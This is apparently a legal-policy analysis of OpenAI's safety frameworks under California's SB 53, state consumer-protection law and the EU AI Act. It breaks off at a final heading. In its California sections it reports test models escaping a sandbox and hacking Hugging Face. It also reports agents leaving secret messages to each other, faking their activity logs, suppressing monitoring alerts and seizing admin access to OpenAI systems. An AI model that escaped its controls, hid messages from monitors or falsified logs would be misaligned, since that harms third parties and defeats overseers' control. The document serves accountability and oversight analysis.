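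The Attorney General was the only outside authority that could override that reading. A representative told Nolan that the department was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to withdraw the model or add the safeguards in the meantime.

If the note in the system card materially changed the framework, SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification. OpenAI had nothing to republish if the note only explained what the framework had always meant. The best evidence of what OpenAI originally meant would be its drafts and internal emails from 2025, which outsiders have not seen. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

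### A separate document for the law

By then OpenAI had replaced the Preparedness Framework for the purposes of SB 53. On 28 May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under the law. The new document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

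One ordinary reason for having two documents is that the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes much smaller harms. Another is that a company may want to revise its internal practice without publishing a legal justification each time.

The new framework covers four categories of risk and sorts models into three tiers in all but one of them.

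| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Gives help similar to public resources, or technical help with known methods | Greatly helps small groups by automating attacks or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Adds little to a search engine, or helps experts slightly | Enables people with basic training to make known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
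| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably catch it |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | No tiers | No tiers |

OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and expects to deal with that risk mostly by monitoring models after release. It also describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The upper two tiers for cyber risk, and for biological and chemical weapons, repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

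The new tables contain only descriptions and examples, with no column for safeguards. A separate passage commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations that bring risk down to an acceptable level. The SB 53 framework has no counterpart to the line at the center of the February dispute. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, a critic could not cite a sentence in the framework that requires misalignment safeguards at a particular level of cyber ability.

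OpenAI also reserved discretion over assigning tiers. Test results inform the decision that a model has reached a threshold, but the decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Preparedness Framework had nearly the same clause. The clause is sensible because a model can do well on a flawed test, but it also means that an outsider cannot prove a breach just by showing that a model scored above a threshold. Although it gives OpenAI room in choosing a tier, it does little to justify choosing none.

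SB 53 still partly covers the detailed commitments after they move to a voluntary document, because it bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them. If OpenAI publicly claimed in the Preparedness Framework to require a safeguard that it knew it did not require, the Attorney General could sue. But this ban is a narrower basis for enforcement, because the good-faith exception would apply.

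### The missing tiers

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's second accusation on 14 September. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 as a preview in June and in full in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations, which would cost OpenAI at most $3 million if a court counted each release once. Gallagher puts the company's value at $730 billion.

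OpenAI answered that it published its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It said its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". In the document itself, OpenAI goes further and states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework".

Whether OpenAI promised to publish tiers depends mostly on the section on model reporting. There OpenAI wrote that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equated with the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. It also wrote that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, but it did not specifically promise to publish a tier.

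The Midas Project's reading combines this section with the statute. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the results of the assessments it makes under its framework. In its framework, OpenAI sets out tiers for three categories and says it reviews them when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A tier looks like the result of such an assessment. Without the tier, a reader has the test scores but not OpenAI's conclusion about what they mean.

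OpenAI would probably begin its defense with a qualification earlier in the document, which uses tiers to estimate risk only "where appropriate and practicable". SB 53 also asks for summaries and expressly accepts a system card. The company could argue that a summary can describe test results and safeguards without using the framework's labels, and that the Preparedness Framework ratings give readers the same information. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so anyone comparing the two documents could work out that the model met the description of tier 3.

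That defense is strongest for cyber offense and for biological and chemical weapons, where the two sets of thresholds nearly match. OpenAI hardly needs it for harmful manipulation, since the framework has no tiers to publish for that risk. SB 53 does not list manipulation as a catastrophic risk, and the framework seems to include it because of the European code. It is unclear whether California could penalize a company for neglecting a commitment made to satisfy another jurisdiction.

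Loss of control is the hardest category for OpenAI, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating from which a reader could infer the tier. OpenAI did report in Astra's system card that the model was much less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorized or destructive actions in tests of browsing and office work. It also discussed how reliably people can catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. But the tiers depend on how well a model can deceive its monitors and how long it can work alone, so a reader cannot infer Astra's tier from a lower rate of bad behavior. Evading a developer's control is also one of the few forms of catastrophic risk that SB 53 names.

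The public record does not show whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally and left them out of the system cards, or never assigned them. If it did assign them, the dispute would be about whether "results" include the tier. If it did not, the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, and OpenAI would have to explain why using the tiers was not appropriate or practicable.

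California's Attorney General has since sued OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

### Who should bear the ambiguity

OpenAI admitted in February that its text was unclear and then relied on its own account of what it had meant. One response is that a court should resolve any real ambiguity in a company's rules for itself against the company. Under a similar rule in California's Civil Code, courts interpret a contract against the party that caused the uncertainty when other methods of interpretation fail. A safety framework is not a contract, so a court would not have to follow that rule, but the reasons behind it apply fairly well to frameworks too.

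OpenAI is best able to prevent ambiguity in its framework. It wrote the text and can revise it at any time, and SB 53 requires only that it publish material changes with a justification. An outsider who finds two meanings in the text cannot get an official answer about which is right. The law's purpose also counts against relying on private intentions. Legislators wanted the public to know how developers manage catastrophic risk, and people can only know what the published words convey to them. A company that may explain its meaning after seeing test results can choose the explanation that suits those results, even if OpenAI did not do this.

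There are two main objections to resolving a framework's ambiguities against the company that wrote it. One is the fair notice defense, though it is weaker for a company that wrote the rule. The more serious objection is that this approach would reward vague frameworks, because critics can dispute a company's reading of a specific commitment but have almost no basis for disputing its reading of a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The approach works when a text has two definite meanings, but it does little when the text openly leaves the choice to the company, as "holistic judgment" does.

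OpenAI's documents fit this prediction. In February the critics could rely on a specific requirement in a table, but by the end of May the document OpenAI offered for SB 53 contained no such requirement. This does not prove that the dispute caused the change, since OpenAI also had to satisfy the European code.

Anthropic's experience suggests that making a framework legally enforceable gives its developer a reason to promise less, whoever gets the benefit of the doubt when the text is ambiguous. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to Gallagher, who writes for an organization that campaigns on the subject, the compliance document defines risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them. Anthropic published it before the GPT-5.3-Codex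 dispute, when no one could have known how a court would treat ambiguity. A strict rule on ambiguity might add to the incentive to promise less, but abandoning the rule would not remove it.

A strict rule could also shift the dispute from the framework's wording to the model's test results. If High cyber ability clearly triggered expensive safeguards, a company that wanted to avoid them would have more reason to conclude that its model was not High. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Unless someone else could test the model, the company would still judge its abilities, even if it could no longer decide what the framework meant.

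Under a narrower rule, a court could accept a company's reading if the company had published it before testing the model, and otherwise adopt the reading a careful outsider would take from the text. This would protect a developer that noticed an ambiguity early and fixed it. The rule would work against OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex case because OpenAI published its clarification on the day of release. Its staff were probably already using the model by then, and the safeguard was meant to cover internal use.

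A rule for interpreting ambiguous frameworks cannot make a company write a precise one. To require precision, the Attorney General would have to rely on SB 53's penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". The act requires a framework to describe how the developer applies mitigations based on the results of its capability assessments. The Attorney General could argue that a promise of "appropriate" mitigations, with none tied to any tier, does not meet this requirement. OpenAI would answer that the legislature asked only how a developer "approaches" the subject, and that a general description is enough. An enforcer would have a considerably easier case under New York's stricter wording. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

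## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, and it kept them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI said they were looking for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model.

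After OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, state officials and outside experts argued over which obligations, if any, the company had broken. They looked at SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the lawsuit that followed relies on much older laws.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. According to KQED, this is because the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

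The exclusion is narrower than that account suggests. One type of reportable incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute exempts such deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A critic could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. It would be harder to show that the deception materially raised the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and Snow's reading is strongest on that point.

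His answer does not bind the Attorney General or a court, because the office has no power to make rules on the question. It would still make it hard to win a penalty for failing to report. OpenAI could not have relied on the statement, which came after the 15 days had passed, but could cite it as proof that the law was unclear even to the officials who receive the reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

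### Whether OpenAI should have halted development

The Preparedness Framework has a Critical threshold above the High rating that caused the February dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, describes two ways a model can reach it in cybersecurity. The model can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

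Several experts thought the July models had reached the threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had disputed OpenAI's reading in February, said the unreleased model seemed to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading of it would say yes". But Johnson noted that OpenAI could disagree, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used satisfied the phrase "all severity levels". The threshold might require more serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

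That phrase helps OpenAI with only half of the definition, because the part about new attacks on a well-defended target has no severity condition. To dispute that part, OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended, that the attack was not new, or that the models had more than a general goal to work from. The last argument looks weak, since OpenAI had set the models a test and they chose the target themselves. In July, outsiders could not easily judge how well Hugging Face had protected itself. They also could not tell how much each model had contributed, which matters because the threshold applies to a single model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was itself Critical, OpenAI had released a model that it had rated one level too low, at High.

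OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said only that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Nobody could compel a fuller answer at that stage. By July the Preparedness Framework was voluntary under SB 53, since OpenAI had switched to a different document for that law on 28 May. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so some of the relevant conduct may date from when the Preparedness Framework still applied.

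The incident also weakened OpenAI's position in the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that its framework required safeguards against misalignment only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. GPT-5.6 already had a High rating, and the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnson asked, "where are the safeguards now". Even under OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with", a model that could do this needed safeguards, so the company could no longer win the dispute with that reading. It would have to argue either that the safeguards existed and failed, or that days of unsupervised work by a large group of agents did not show autonomy in any one model.

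OpenAI did give a Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in early September, and later tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported the rating. The rating did not settle whether the July models had also qualified, and it raised a new question of whether OpenAI had kept its promise to halt. Releasing a Critical model was consistent with that promise only if OpenAI had by then specified the necessary safeguards or changed the rule, and it had been rewriting the framework in August.

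### From the investigation to the lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The state needed a subpoena because the public account of the incident had large gaps. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report could describe what the agents did but not establish whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. With a subpoena, the state can obtain the internal drafts and emails that the Midas Project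 could not.

In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI produced little in response to the subpoena, supplying public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". He says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or in the complaint's opening paragraphs. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also describes only unfair competition and nuisance as legal grounds. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers any "unlawful" business practice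 and plaintiffs often use it to enforce other statutes.

Bonta's main allegation is that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring. He says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a more specific charge, that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents in one incident gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. That count does not show how serious the typical incident was.

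OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the leading labs had found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Bonta cites that disclosure against OpenAI, which could in turn cite it as evidence of candor, though it came too late to correct what people had believed in July.

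### What the public understood

The unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to show that members of the public were likely to be misled, but not that the company intended to deceive them. In February OpenAI answered its critics by explaining what it had intended a line in its framework to mean. That explanation matters little in a deception case, because the judge asks how the people who read the published words would have understood them.

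If the Headwaters account is right, the alleged failure of monitoring is an example. OpenAI could say that its staff understood the promised monitoring to exclude some activities, such as experiments on unreleased models. Bonta could answer that an ordinary reader would have expected the monitoring to cover the most dangerous experiments first. The judge would not need to decide which reading the drafters intended.

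The general unfair competition law also covers promises that OpenAI moved out of the document it uses for SB 53, and it lacks the good-faith exception in SB 53's ban on misleading statements. A company that puts its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy can therefore still be sued if it publishes the policy and does not follow it.

OpenAI might argue in its defense that the Constitution protects its safety posts as contributions to a public debate. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it over its public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let that case proceed, reasoning that a company describing its own operations to potential customers is engaged in commercial speech. OpenAI could also point to its disclosures, including a statement in the February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it monitored its staff's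 use of the tool only after the fact. Bonta could reply that few users read system cards and that the passage was about something else.

The defense most relevant to safety frameworks is that a vague boast is not deceptive, because no reasonable person relies on it. A court might well treat "we take safety seriously" that way, but probably not a promise to halt development at a defined threshold. General law gives companies the same incentive as SB 53 to keep their promises vague, and perhaps a stronger one, since it applies to everything they publish. Bonta's nuisance claim partly avoids this problem, because it does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything.

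### What counts as safe testing

In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI created one by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was flawed. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Under this theory, OpenAI's internal rules and warnings are evidence of what it knew and what precautions it thought feasible. A company could follow its own framework fully and still lose if the framework was inadequate.

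"Whether it's a car or a toy," Bonta said at his press conference, people should not build or test dangerous things "without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state makes the same argument in its complaint, saying that the laws against deception and public harm are not new, even if the technology is (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*).

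"Proper safeguards" is as open to interpretation as the "appropriate" mitigations OpenAI promises in its SB 53 framework. No California agency has said how secure a test environment must be for a model with strong hacking skills, so a judge would have to decide after the event, based on testimony from competing experts. OpenAI could say that it had no fair warning of the standard. Its remark that every major lab has the same problem would also support an argument that its precautions were normal for the industry. Industry custom is usually evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive, and the argument is weaker if all the labs had inadequate precautions.

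OpenAI might add that the legislature dealt with this subject in SB 53 and chose not to require more. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that nobody can use the unfair competition law to attack conduct that another statute permits. But the court distinguished permitting conduct from failing to prohibit it. SB 53 did not require a report of the July incident, according to Snow, but nothing in it permits a company to let its models break into another company's servers.

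If Bonta wins, the judge could order specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which goes beyond the penalties in SB 53. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would probably study it as the nearest thing to an official standard. One trial judge would hold much of the power, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury in government suits under the unfair competition law, and appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, which usually include whether a statement was likely to mislead.

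The penalty is hard to predict because it depends on what the judge counts as a violation. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so 200 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. If the judge counted only 80 losses of control, OpenAI would owe at most $400,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted misleading statements. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of deceptive marketing communications about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges. Until a judge orders otherwise, OpenAI can continue to decide how it tests.

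General law also lets private parties start a dispute. They can seek an injunction under the unfair competition law if they have lost money or property. Four days before Bonta's suit, several nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in the same court. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, which weakens OpenAI's objection to being singled out, except as a criticism of Bonta. Unless the court coordinates the cases, two judges could reach different views of what safe testing requires.

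### The restructuring agreement

OpenAI has separate obligations to Bonta's office dating from 2025, when it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit foundation. The Attorney General supervises charities in California, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta to resolve the state's concerns. Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to add safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

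That power gives the committee a say in disputes like the one over the Critical threshold, and makes the threshold's exact meaning less important. If the committee had thought the July models too dangerous, it could have intervened without deciding whether their exploits covered "all severity levels". Its independence matters because it oversaw OpenAI's review of the incident. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has joined a coalition asking Bonta to revisit the agreement and evaluate whether the foundation has kept its commitments.

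In a dispute over the memorandum, a court would also apply different rules of interpretation, asking what both sides intended, as shown mainly by the agreement's words. OpenAI's account of its intentions would count for more than in a deception case, but only if Bonta's office had shared that understanding. Bonta would have his own records of the negotiations, whereas no outsider took part in drafting the Preparedness Framework. The caption of his complaint does not rely on the agreement.

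### OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53

OpenAI's proposals in August for a stronger SB 53 would close part of the gap that the incident exposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposals would require developers to monitor their models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls. OpenAI proposed defining the conduct the law should cover as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information".

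This wording is clearer than the present law and would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but an incident must meet both conditions. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. If they altered the site without exposing anything confidential, the incident would fall outside the definition. The takeover of OpenAI's own critical systems would also fall outside it, because OpenAI is not a third party to itself, although the proposed cybersecurity duty might cover the takeover. A developer would also be the first to judge whether its model's conduct "could" have compromised confidential information, usually before anyone outside the company knew that something had happened.

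## The European Commission and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In California, the state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

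The European Commission, the EU's executive, has far more control over what the AI Act means than any California official has over SB 53. It publishes its interpretation of the rules, investigates developers through its AI Office, decides whether they have complied, and can fine those that have not. It is the only enforcer of the duties on general-purpose models, so developers do not face different interpretations from 27 national regulators. A developer that disagrees with the Commission can sue in the EU's courts, but it generally has to comply while the case is pending.

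### The Commission's own interpretation

The European Commission set out its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), two weeks before the duties began. It wrote that the guidelines do not bind developers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But it said it would base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores them should expect a dispute.

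A developer normally cannot ask a court to strike down the guidelines, because EU courts hear direct challenges only to acts with binding legal effects. It must wait until the Commission applies the guidelines in a decision against it. American laboratories defeated the FDA's rule on medical tests before any of them had to comply. The guidelines constrain the Commission to some extent. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has held that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing guidelines and must justify any departure from them. A developer that followed the AI guidelines could use the same argument against a fine.

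The broad definition of a single "model" in the Commission's guidelines can affect when a developer's duties apply. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the first and most general stage of training, and treats anything the same developer later builds on that run as the same model. This lets it apply some duties before release, since developers must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life. But the definition could also help a developer delay compliance. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a developer could argue that a new version built on an old pre-training run keeps the 2027 deadline.

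### The Code of Practice and the companies that declined it

The Act sets broad duties for developers of systemic-risk models, who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, turns these duties into more specific measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

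Signing the Code is voluntary and does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. Only formal European standards will do that, once the EU approves them. Signatories still benefit in practice, because the Commission will mostly check whether they follow the Code and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A developer that does not sign has to show that its own measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests that non-signatories do this by comparing their measures with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

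Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes its own safety framework, as OpenAI did with the one behind its Frontier Governance Framework. The EU therefore also has to deal with companies interpreting rules they wrote themselves. But the AI Office has an advantage over California's Attorney General because signatories must give it the full framework, and it can question unclear passages before anyone alleges a breach.

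Meta is the most prominent developer that refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint has some basis. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and test them against deliberate attacks, but it does not expressly require outside testers, whereas the Code generally does. Meta could reasonably worry that a signatory that fell short of the Code would struggle to argue that the Act required less.

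Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because the Code at least indicates what the Commission will accept. Meta has to find out for itself whether its alternatives are good enough.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Under the guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for that subject. xAI therefore has to prove by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright, but can rely on the Code for safety.

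### Contesting the systemic-risk label

The developer is the first to decide whether its model passes the threshold of 10^25 training operations. It must estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold.

Estimating the computation used to train a model involves some interpretation. According to the European Commission, a developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps only 10 must count the computation behind all 100. It does not have to count failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to train this one. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer close to the threshold has some freedom to decide whether it has crossed it.

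When a developer notifies the Commission, it can also argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer's natural argument is that its model lags well behind the leaders, which it can support with test scores and training details. The Commission accepts that this standard will rise as models improve. That should help a developer whose model only just passes 10^25 operations, because the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those available when legislators chose that threshold.

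The Commission has adopted two interpretations that make the exception harder to use. First, it does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. In its view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the developer is managing. A developer could reply that the Act lets it rely on the model's "specific characteristics" and does not exclude safeguards from these. But if safeguards counted, developers could use them to avoid the duty to keep checking whether they work, so the Commission's position seems more consistent with the purpose of the Act.

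Second, when a developer denies that its model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission considers whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and does not use the word "manifestly", which appears in a similar provision of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has borrowed a stricter test from another law.

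Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Until the Commission decides, the developer must meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. Those duties end on the day the Commission notifies the developer that it accepts the arguments, but if it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk after considering other criteria. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider that designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

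### Becoming a provider by modifying a model

Many companies take a model that someone else trained and train it further. The Act makes the "provider" of a model responsible for it but does not say when such a company becomes the provider of the modified version. According to the Commission, it does so when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to measure, the Commission proposes an "indicative criterion" under which the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original model did.

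For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the limit is about 3.3×10^24. The table applies it to two companies that each modify the model.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used for the modification | 2×10^24 | 4×10^24 |
| Share of the original training | 20% | 40% |
| More than a third? | No | Yes |
| Becomes a provider? | Normally not | Normally yes |
| True figure if the estimate is off by up to 30% | 1.4 to 2.6×10^24 | 2.8 to 5.2×10^24 |

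Company B would have to document its changes and apply a copyright policy to its new training data. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The original model falls just short of that threshold, but the Commission also counts the computation used to create any existing model that a developer builds on, which brings Company B's version to 1.4×10^25. Company B would therefore have to notify the Commission or argue for an exemption.

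Training Company A's version took 1.2×10^25 floating-point operations in total, which is also above the systemic-risk threshold, but Company A has no obligations because it is not a provider. If the original developer had done the same extra training, the Commission would have treated that training as part of the same model, and the developer would have had to notify it.

The rule can also produce odd results when the original developer keeps its figures secret. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company modifying it cannot know or estimate its training computation, the company must use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold. Suppose the original used 10^26 operations. Company B's modification would then be only 4 percent of the original training, far below a third. But if Company B could not know or estimate this, it would have to apply the lower threshold and would become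 a provider, with the duties that brings.

The rule's more serious weakness is that computation is a poor measure of some dangerous changes. A small amount of extra training can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Commission could argue that such a change significantly increases systemic risk even if it uses far less computation than the one-third threshold, because the criterion is only indicative. The company could respond by citing the Commission's *General FAQ*, which describes the one-third rule as though it were the whole test. The company might still lose on what the Act means, but the argument could help it avoid or reduce a fine.

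### Models used only inside a company

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they use but never release. The question of coverage matters more as developers use their strongest models to help build the next ones.

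The argument against covering unreleased models rests on the Act's definitions. A provider is someone who places a model "on the market", which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that these definitions together mean the duties to test models and report incidents begin only when a model is released. On this reading, a model that escaped from a laboratory could be dangerous but unregulated.

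The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Under its guidelines, a developer places a model on the market if, for example, it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This comes from one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. The recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that meet neither condition. The Commission has inferred that internal uses outside this exemption count as placing the model on the market. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles, so a developer could argue that using a model internally does not "supply" it to anyone.

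The Commission could also use its broad definition of a single model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat the two as one model and apply the duties to both. A research model from a separate run would be a harder case. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI's use of the model was essential to OpenAI's services, perhaps because the model wrote code for them.

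For a model used only for experiments, the narrower reading fits the text better. The Commission has a stronger case when a commercial product relies heavily on a model, even if customers never use that model directly. EU judges give considerable weight to a law's purpose, and it would be strange if a developer could avoid the rules on losing control of AI by keeping its most capable model in-house. But EU judges are also reluctant to punish a company under a rule it could not have understood in advance.

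Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The July attack involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as an unreleased one. An incident caused entirely by an unreleased model would test the Commission's interpretation directly.

### What the Commission can order

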